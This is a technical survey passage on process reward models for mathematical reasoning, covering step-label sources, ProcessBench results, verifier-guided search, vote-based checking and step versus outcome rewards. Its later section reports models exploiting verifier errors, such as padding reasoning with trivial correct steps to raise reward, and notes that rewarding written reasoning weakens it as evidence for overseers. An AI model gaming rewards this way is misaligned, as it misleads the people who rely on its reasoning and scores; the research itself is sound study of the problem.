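*Math-Shepherd* introduced this way of labelling steps, inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to rate a position by playing it out. It used the open model LLemma-7B to write eight continuations from each step, and produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

They labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. With more continuations, hard labels became less accurate because more wrong steps passed, as the calculation above predicts, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Verifiers trained on hard and soft labels still performed about equally well.

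The 86% may be too high for new problems. The 160 steps came from GSM8K's training problems, and labels were much worse when the model writing the continuations hadn't trained on the questions.

The resulting verifiers still worked well by the standards of the time. When choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem, they beat outcome verifiers by 1.7 to 4.1 points with three large solvers. On MATH they also beat a verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes the latter result to having four times as much data and to the fact that GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, while other models wrote the test solutions.

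### A test of finding the mistake

*ProcessBench* (2024), the source of many of the F1 scores in earlier sections, tests whether a verifier finds mistakes in the right place, which best-of-N selection can't show. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. As on Hard2Verify, the official score (F1) is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.

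Half of the solutions have the right final answer, but many of those contain a wrong step:

| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

An outcome label is therefore a much poorer guide to sound reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones. Existing step-wise verifiers also generally did poorly in the first tests on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

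### The three sources compared

Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter discriminative verifiers on each kind of label, then tested them on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
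|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels, from PRM800K, gave the best error detection from the fewest solutions. They cover only MATH problems, but their advantage held on the two harder sets. The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison of label sources because only they use the same solutions. In that comparison, labels from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, beat those from Monte Carlo estimation by 6.4 points.

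The results on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, show what kinds of mistakes the verifiers learned to make:

| Source of labels | First wrong step found | Flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge model | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The verifier trained on the new Monte Carlo data rejected almost half of the flawless solutions, as we'd expect if correct steps in hard problems are often marked wrong because the model can't finish from them. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data was far too lenient, so Monte Carlo labeling can bias a verifier in either direction. The verifier trained on the judge's labels was also lenient, though it was better at detecting errors.

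### Keeping the labels that agree

The Qwen team addressed this by keeping only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on them did far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Both methods can miss the same error, so they can agree on a wrong label. A filter like this can also remove long traces disproportionately, as happened in Lee and colleagues' fourteen-subject study.

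Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on a larger dataset before filtering, but hard labels worked much better after filtering cut it from 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. A soft label gives a correct step less than full credit just because the rest of the problem is hard. Hard labels worked best when one successful continuation was enough to mark a step correct, and got worse as more were required.

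The team then trained the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM verifiers from the previous section on filtered hard labels. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o as a prompted judge and 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

### Good selection with poor error detection

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* also compares the larger verifier with an outcome verifier of the same size:

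| 72-billion-parameter verifier | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Step-wise | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The verifiers appear equally good when compared only by best-of-8 selection, but the outcome verifier scores low on ProcessBench. That low score is unsurprising because the outcome verifier wasn't built to judge partial solutions.

One reason is that best-of-N selection gives full credit for a right answer with bad reasoning, so a verifier loses nothing by approving it. The researchers tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, a verifier trained on PRM800K found the wrong step in 38% of them, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 4%. (The GSM8K part of this test has only seven solutions, so the averages are rough.)

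Some step-wise verifiers also seem to rely mainly on the final answer. For Math-Shepherd's verifier and three others, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum or product rule, that score largely determines the ranking. The paper attributes this pattern to developers tuning verifiers for best-of-N selection. Hard Monte Carlo labels could also cause it, since in Tim's trace the first step they mark wrong is the final answer.

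Best-of-8 scores seem to barely reflect differences in error detection, and none of the four verifiers in the comparison of label sources beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The paper describes the rankings on the two tests as opposite. That is too strong, because Math-Shepherd's data came last on both and the best-of-8 scores span only 1.6 points.

### How label noise compounds

When a verifier multiplies its step scores, random labelling mistakes add to the random part of its log-error. A consistently harsh or lenient labeller adds to the constant bias, which dominates on long traces.

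Suppose a harsh labeller marks 5% of correct steps as wrong, and a verifier learns to match those labels exactly. It gives every clearly correct step 0.95, so if step scores are multiplied, a flawless trace scores 0.60 at ten steps and 0.08 at fifty. If a lenient labeller instead passes 30% of wrong steps, a step with a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.93, and after fifty such steps the trace's score is about five times too high. More training data reduces the variance but not the bias, because the verifier still learns the labeller's systematic errors.

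Random flips also bias the labels slightly toward "wrong", because most steps are correct and so most flips turn "correct" into "wrong". If 2% of labels flip at random, the average label for a correct step is 0.98 instead of 1.

Labels that are harsher on hard problems lower the scores of all candidate solutions to those problems. This bias mostly cancels when ranking solutions to the same problem, but it still matters when comparing scores with a fixed threshold. This may be why the verifier that rejected almost half of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions still did as well as the other verifiers in best-of-8 selection.

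### Step judgements from outcome rewards

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a method for training a generative verifier without any step labels. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its check, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

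For each solution, the verifier writes several checks, and training compares each check's reward with the group's average. If six of eight checks predict the outcome correctly, each of those six gets an advantage of +0.25 and each of the others gets −0.75. Training then makes everything in the successful checks more likely, including their step labels. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, careful checks should become more common.

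Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the written check $Z$ gives about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the model represents ($R$) before it starts writing. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$. The second is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$, the verifier's error rate. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. With an initial uncertainty of 1 bit, an error rate of 10% and a remaining uncertainty of 0.1 bits, the check must carry at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

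This doesn't explain how the verifier learns to locate mistakes. A check that revealed only whether a solution contains a mistake could satisfy the inequality, because that is already information about the step labels taken together. The support for TIPS therefore comes from its experiments.

The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. They compared TIPS with AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels, and with SCAN, which reduces noise in Monte Carlo labels.

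| Model and method | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoPSV | 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN | Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | None | 60.3 |
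| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

The thinking version beat Qwen's 72-billion-parameter step-wise verifier, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 79 as prompted judges. It scored below o1-mini's 87.9.

Training raised the model's F1 by 13.9 points when it could reason before labelling, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output labels alone. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the larger gain, since training the same model to solve mathematics problems lowered its ProcessBench score by about a point. Some of the gain may come from learning to follow the task, though. Before training, the thinking model scored lower on GSM8K (52.1) than on the harder MATH problems (70.1), which would be odd if its only weakness were finding mistakes.

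TIPS raised the thinking model's ProcessBench score by almost 25 points, but the model's best-of-8 selection score rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. This is another case where a large change in error detection barely affected selection.

The method works better in some settings than in others. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome predictions kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can learn to tell that a solution is wrong without learning where the error is. On *AgentProcessBench*, the tool-use benchmark from the previous section, TIPS improved three models' success at finding the first wrong step by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, but the best reached only 49.1%. An agent can fail without taking a wrong step if it omits a necessary action.

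### Combining a few step labels with many outcome labels

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use both kinds of label to train a discriminative verifier. It estimates two probabilities at each step: a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils reasoning that was sound, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes reasoning that was not. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

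$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t,\qquad g_0=1.$$

Without repairs, this is the product from Conditional Reward Modeling, which can only fall, but with them the score can recover. In one of the paper's examples, a solution simplifying $7/\sqrt{75}$ proposes cancelling a factor of 7 that the denominator doesn't have, and the score drops from 0.99 to 0.40. The next step correctly simplifies $\sqrt{75}$, and the score rises to 0.80.

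Step labels train $g_t$ at each step that people have marked, and outcome labels train the final value, $g_T$. Because $g_T$ depends on all the earlier probabilities, an outcome label can also adjust the scores of earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and added three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over six solvers and sample sizes from 8 to 128.

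| Verifier | Labels | Best of N | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-wise | Step | 69.1% | 56.6 |
| Outcome label copied to every step | Outcome | 73.9% | 37.6 |
| Ordinary step-wise, plus outcome label on last step | Both | 73.6% | 61.5 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | Step | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | Outcome | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |
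| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered Monte Carlo | 74.1% | 70.5 |

A verifier trained only on outcome labels chose answers almost as well as one trained on both outcome and step labels, but scored 9.6 points lower at finding mistakes. Beam search reached 59.7% with step labels alone, 69.5% with outcome labels alone and 72.2% with both. The best-of-N test used only the last step's score, which puts verifiers trained on PRM800K's labels at a disadvantage. There were also more outcome labels than step-labelled solutions, so the comparison doesn't show which kind would help more in equal numbers.

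The formula can be rewritten as $g_t=\beta_t+\kappa_t g_{t-1}$, with $\kappa_t=1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$, so $\kappa_t$ determines how much of a scoring error carries over to the next step. Its median in the trained verifier was 0.09, at which an error of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.05 after one step and 0.004 after two. Scoring errors therefore hardly accumulate, but mainly because the verifier scores the solution almost afresh at each step. In an example solution with no mistakes, the "repair" probability is above 0.8 at every step, even though there is nothing to repair.

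### Which labels to pay for

These results give little reason to collect step labels for choosing among finished answers in mathematics. For locating mistakes, the need for step labels depends on the kind of verifier. Gan and colleagues' discriminative verifier still needed some human step labels to do well. TIPS needed none and scored higher, but it used a generative verifier, which is slower, and a base model that could already check steps fairly well. TIPS was not compared with the same model rewarded for labeling steps correctly on the same 3,200 solutions, so it is unclear whether step labels would have improved it further.

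Outcome labels and Monte Carlo estimation require a reliable way to check the final answer. Where there isn't one, as with many legal or medical questions, step labels have to come from people or a judge model.

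## Does checking steps while the answer is being written help?

Checking steps during writing helps most when a system can finish only a few traces. With many traces, it can do worse than no checking, because an imperfect verifier sometimes discards every good partial trace. Going back to earlier steps, checking less often, and voting on very small steps can each reduce this harm under different conditions.

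### How a search loses the right answer

In each round, beam search keeps only the partial traces that the verifier scores highest. A dropped trace never returns, so the search fails if every sound partial trace falls below the cut in any one round. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, independently, at least one sound trace survives $T$ rounds with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

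Best-of-N selection discards no traces until they are finished, so it can't lose a sound trace this way. But the model then has to write a whole sound trace without help. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake. The table gives the chance that at least one sound trace remains for the final choice, assuming that in a search the model always writes at least one correct next step.

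| Steps | Sixteen separate traces | Search, 1% loss per round | Search, 0.1% loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 98% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 9% | 37% | 90% |

Both methods do worse on longer traces. The search loses more sound traces as the number of rounds grows, but at 100 steps the model almost never writes a sound trace unaided, so the search still does much better.

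More attempts favour separate traces. At 30 steps, a single unaided trace is sound 21% of the time, compared with 74% for the weaker search, but the chance that at least one of six such traces is sound is 76%. Keeping more partial traces should also lower the search's loss rate, so in practice separate traces could need more than six attempts to overtake it.

### Falling behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found such crossovers with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They compared repeated sampling, in which the model writes separate traces, with two versions of beam search. One version used a step-wise verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The other used a value model, which learns from outcome labels to estimate the chance that a partial trace will end in the right answer. They measured coverage, the share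 of problems for which at least one finished trace is right.

On GSM8K, search with the step-wise verifier beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points with one finished trace per problem. By 16 traces it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at 4 traces. At 32 traces, it led that search by about 20 points and search with the step-wise verifier by nearly 30.

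The losses were mostly larger on harder problems. This table shows how far search was ahead of repeated sampling (or behind it) with DeepSeekMath, in points of coverage:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 trace | Value model, 32 traces | Step-wise, 1 trace | Step-wise, 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
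| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues used Monte Carlo estimation, counting a partial trace as workable if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches that used the value model as verifier, the language model had written workable partial traces, but the verifier ranked them all too low to keep. Writing more candidates didn't solve this. As the number of candidate first steps grew to 256, the verifier's success at keeping a workable one rose slightly, levelled off or fell.

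When the system relied less on the scores, picking traces at random with a preference for high scores, the share of rounds that kept a workable trace rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Finishing each partial trace once and scoring the result with the same verifier raised the share by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the verifier judged finished traces more accurately than unfinished ones. Both tests covered single rounds, not whole searches.

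The comparison gives search more computation than ordinary sampling. The model wrote eight candidates per step for each trace it kept, so each finished trace required generating roughly eight times as much text as an ordinary sample. With equal computation, the crossovers would probably come sooner.

In another way the comparison is harsh, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any of 32 answers is right, even if nobody can tell which one. Yu and colleagues note that coverage is the right measure when an exact checker selects the answer, as in formal theorem proving. For other uses it is only an upper limit on accuracy. They also suspect that noisy labels in Math-Shepherd's data weakened their step-wise verifier, and they didn't test larger verifiers. The crossover points could therefore be quite different with current models.

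In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search worked best when computation was plentiful, and that best-of-N selection was the practical choice when it was scarce. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' result, but that result was for beam search, which can't return to a branch it left earlier as tree search can.

### A search that can go back

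Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove that going back can stop a verifier's errors from building up. Their verifier estimates the value of a partial trace, which for a right-or-wrong task is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. If the values are exact, a system can choose each next step with probability proportional to

$$\text{the model's probability of the step}\times\text{the value of the trace with that step added}.$$

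The finished traces are then all correct, and their relative frequencies are the same as when the model writes unaided. The goal is to match this whole distribution, not just to produce one right answer.

Small verifier errors can undermine checking during generation. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it has no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every string ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two extra *a*'s, which is less than the ordinary random variation of about five either way. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, while the ordinary variation is only 50, so almost no string looks like a typical correct one. The distance from the correct distribution grows at least in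 proportion to $\varepsilon_V\sqrt{H}$ until it levels off, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the relative error and $H$ is the number of steps.

Every string in this example is still correct, but the strings are less varied. In a second example, the verifier is one step late, so its score for a trace ignores the newest step. Choosing steps by these scores is no better than letting the model write unaided. A late score can still show that the previous step was bad, which is useful if the system can go back and change it.

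Rohatgi and colleagues' procedure, VGB, allows this:

1. Start with an empty trace.
2. Give each possible next step a weight, the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the extended trace.
3. Give "delete the last step" a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current trace.
4. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, pick one of the moves in proportion to its weight.
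5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the trace if it is finished, or start again if it isn't.

Suppose the verifier detects Tim's 8-dollar mistake one step late. The trace scores 0.6 after step 3, but only 0.1 after any step 4. The forward moves have a total weight of 0.1 and deleting step 3 has a weight of 0.6, so when the system moves, it deletes the mistake 86% of the time.

With exact scores, the system backtracks half the time even when nothing is wrong, because a trace's value equals the average value after its next step. It therefore drifts back and forth and needs on the order of $H^2$ moves to get through $H$ steps.

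Errors in the scores of partial traces affect only how long the walk takes, not its final result. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes a partial or finished trace $y$, and $\hat V(y)$ its score. If we multiply all the weights at each trace by $\pi$ of that trace, the link between $y$ and the trace one step shorter has the weight $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$ from both ends. A random walk with symmetric weights eventually visits each trace in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished trace has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. If an exact check scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the walk reaches right answers in proportion to $\pi(y)$ and never reaches wrong ones.

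The main theorem assumes that exact final check and requires every partial score to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value. The number of moves is then proportional to $H^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4$, ignoring logarithmic terms. A single run ends on a finished trace with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon_V)H)$, so repeating runs to get a finished trace brings the total to about $H^3$ moves. A modified version reduces this to $H^2$.

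These conditions are hard for real verifiers to meet. If a sound partial trace has a true value of 0.5 and the verifier scores it 0.005, the error factor is 100 and the bound on the number of moves grows 100-million-fold. A single error like this can make the guarantee useless, though the procedure might still work.

A second theorem requires accuracy only on average and no exact final check, but its guarantee is much weaker. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a correct trace drawn from the target distribution is at most $48H(1+\varepsilon_V)^2/\delta$ times less likely under VGB than under the target. For $H=100$ steps, $\varepsilon_V=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that factor is 192,000. The required number of moves also grows with $H^5$.

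The experiments were small and included no mathematics benchmark. On strings of 32 brackets, none of the standard block-by-block methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the forward-only method did, and the two performed about equally well on two other measures. In most cases, these benefits required extra computation. The experiments also stopped each run at the first finished trace, a procedure the theorems don't cover.

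### Is the finest checking best?

Pruning less often is another way to lose fewer good traces. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, using a search that calls the verifier once every $g$ steps. This is beam search when $g=1$ and best-of-N selection when $g$ is the length of the whole solution.

In each cycle the verifier keeps the best $B_1$ traces. The model extends each by $g-1$ steps without writing alternatives, then writes $B_2$ versions of the following step. For every step of progress, the model therefore writes

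$$\frac{g-1+B_2}{g}$$

steps per kept trace. With $B_2=4$, this is 4 steps at $g=1$ and 2 steps at $g=3$, so checking every third step halves the writing as well as cutting the verifier calls by two thirds.

Frequent checks were often redundant. More than half the time, the verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 88% of MATH500 when a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier checked every third step, and about 87.5% when the verifier checked every step, which took four times the computation.

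The best interval between checks depended on the solver. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with a check every second step and worse with one every fourth. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no special mathematics training, did best on MATH with a check at every step. Less frequent checking generally worked better with larger computing budgets.

Evidence conflicts on whether harder problems need more frequent checks. Harder MATH problems did, but on 90 AIME problems, which are harder still, all three solver-verifier pairs tended to do better with sparser checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps more on AIME, or that the verifier is less reliable there. The second explanation fits Yu and colleagues' finding that verifiers drop more good traces on hard problems, but neither group tested it directly.

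Chen and colleagues then chose $g$ for each difficulty level and budget using 250 separate problems. They compared the result on MATH500 with beam search, best-of-N selection and DVTS, a variant of beam search that explores several separate trees:

| Traces per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Adjusted interval | Computation, compared with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
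| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The saving in computation is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, which is less than a point over DVTS. The method also relies on MATH's difficulty labels, which a new question wouldn't have. Because a larger $g$ also means fewer alternatives, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking less often. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) still treats the best mix of fine and coarse checking as an open question.

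### Voting on a million small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for very fine checking. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

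The system used no trained verifier. For each move, it asked the small model gpt-4.1-mini for the next move and the resulting position, and repeated the question until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins a step with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

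For $s$ independent steps, the chance of a perfect run is this number to the power $s$:

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, taking one vote per step has practically no chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes needed per step rises slowly as tasks get longer.

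Here it is best to ask for one move per call. If each call produces $m$ moves, all of them must be right for the vote to count, and the expected computation is roughly proportional to $1/p^{m-1}$. With $p=0.99$, asking for 100 moves at a time multiplies the computation by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

Several features of the task made this possible. Every prompt contained the full strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each call included the previous move and the complete current position, so the model didn't have to read a long history. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the system could count matching votes. The steps were also about equally hard, and the errors were nearly independent. In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

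Even so, some errors clustered. One move took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a stack. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such problems by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten.

Most mathematical reasoning lacks this structure. Two correct next steps can look very different, and choosing a strategy is often the hard part. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each vote is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

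Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model itself splits up the task and votes on each split. With enough votes, it solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. This version doesn't need a ready-made strategy, but multiplication still has definite answers and splits easily into parts.

### Exact checkers

For some tasks, a program can check each step exactly. A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a precise language and accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Barring a bug, the checker misses no errors, so an accepted proof of 10,000 steps is as certain as one of ten. Sampling more proofs is also safe, because the checker rejects every wrong one.

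An exact checker doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the question. If someone mistakenly translates Tim's problem with a bundle price of 8 dollars, the checker will accept a valid proof that he saves 42. The checker also doesn't test the stated assumptions, and it can't check an ordinary written argument until someone translates it.

A valid step also isn't necessarily useful. In the Towers of Hanoi, a program can reject every illegal move, including the one behind the 18 votes, but it will accept moving the smallest disk back and forth forever. Proof search has the same problem, so it still needs an estimate of which partial proofs are promising. If that estimate is wrong, the search may miss a proof, but the checker will still reject invalid ones.

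## Does a model learn better from step rewards than from outcome rewards?

Step rewards can speed up training because they show which parts of a trace deserve credit, but a model can also learn to exploit errors in those rewards. In theory, neither type of reward is always better. Outcome rewards need at most polynomially more examples than step rewards when the training data already cover the useful steps, but they can be at a serious disadvantage when the model has to find those steps itself. In a direct comparison on a small model, step rewards produced more right answers but less coherent reasoning.

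### One reward for many steps

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded traces more likely. Let $R$ be the reward for a trace and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ the probability that the model writes step $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The basic method moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each term in the sum makes one step more likely, and an outcome reward multiplies every term by the same number. If a model makes Tim's 8-dollar mistake, corrects it and answers 34, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Working out which steps earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

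Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRAG-R1*, turn this observation into a theorem. They train models that answer questions by searching for information over many steps. If a trace of $T$ steps earns a positive outcome reward $r$ and contains a wrong step $a_e$, one update with learning rate $\mu$ changes the probability of that step to about

$$\pi(a_e)\left(1+\mu\,\frac{r}{T}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_e\mid s_e)\bigr\rVert^2\right).$$

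The bracketed expression is greater than 1, so the wrong step becomes more likely no matter how much harm it did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outcome-only training amplifies errors over time.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only updates from rewarded traces. It also omits the usual comparison with other attempts at the same question, as noted in a footnote. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to Tim's problem, and training compares each reward with the group's average of 0.5.

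| Price of the bundle | Traces | Right answers | Rewards minus average | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +0.5 once, −0.5 three times | −1 |
| 16 dollars (right) | 4 | 3 | +0.5 three times, −0.5 once | +1 |

The trace that recovers makes the mistake more likely, but the three that fail outweigh it. The same holds on average without the comparison, although the updates are noisier. An outcome reward tends to make a step more likely only if traces with that step succeed more often than the model's average from the same point. This difference is the step's advantage:

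$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the model's chance of success before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is its chance after it. In the example, the mistake has an advantage of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

So outcome rewards assign credit correctly on average, but they can take many traces to do it. If a mistake lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 200 traces with the mistake and 200 without it. A reliable step label identifies the mistake from a single trace.

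The concern is more justified for mistakes that don't affect the final answer. If the model always repairs the 8-dollar mistake, it has an advantage of zero, and outcome rewards do nothing to discourage it. This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that models trained only on final answers matched the answer accuracy of models trained to imitate human solutions, but reasoned worse.

Jiang and colleagues propose letting the model delete a faulty step from its working memory when it detects an error, so that it can no longer read that step when writing later ones. A second theorem states that the deleted step gets no share of the outcome reward. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the step, and this helps only if the model detects the error. The theorem assumes that the outcome no longer depends on the deleted step. In practice, the model writes a note about the error after reading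 that step, so the note can still pass information from it to later steps.

### Exploiting step rewards

Step rewards avoid the noise of a single final reward, but they introduce the verifier's errors, and training reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly rewards. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' experiments, for example, the model exploited the ordinary step-wise verifier's errors.

A reward of one point per correct step encourages a model to pad its reasoning with trivial true statements. Rewarding the share of correct steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A trace with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75, and repeating two of the correct steps raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the gain from padding, since an extra step can never raise a minimum, but then a single correct step mistakenly given a low score determines the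 reward for the whole trace.

Jiang and colleagues instead limit the total step reward. Their system gives 0.5 points for each correctly formatted action and 1 point for a correctly formatted conclusion, and a language model judge can add up to 1 more point for a useful search or memory operation. If the total exceeds a budget, the system scales all step rewards down to fit. With a budget of 2, for example, ten actions worth 0.5 each would receive 0.2 each. A model can still raise its reward by adding unnecessary actions, but only until the total reaches the budget.

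Rewarding written reasoning also makes a model harder to oversee. The model can learn to write steps that score well, so those steps become weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Step rewards that keep the same goal

One way to limit exploitation is to choose step rewards that lead to the same best behaviour as the outcome reward. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that advantages have this property and $Q$-values don't.

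The reason is easiest to see for written solutions. Let $V_t$ be the chance that some fixed model, the rater, would finish the solution correctly after step $t$. The final value, $V_T$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of step $t$ is then $V_t-V_{t-1}$, and the advantages for a whole trace add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_T-V_0.$$

The intermediate values cancel, as the ratios do in the earlier example of step errors. The starting value $V_0$ is the same for every solution to a question, so the total depends only on whether the answer is right.

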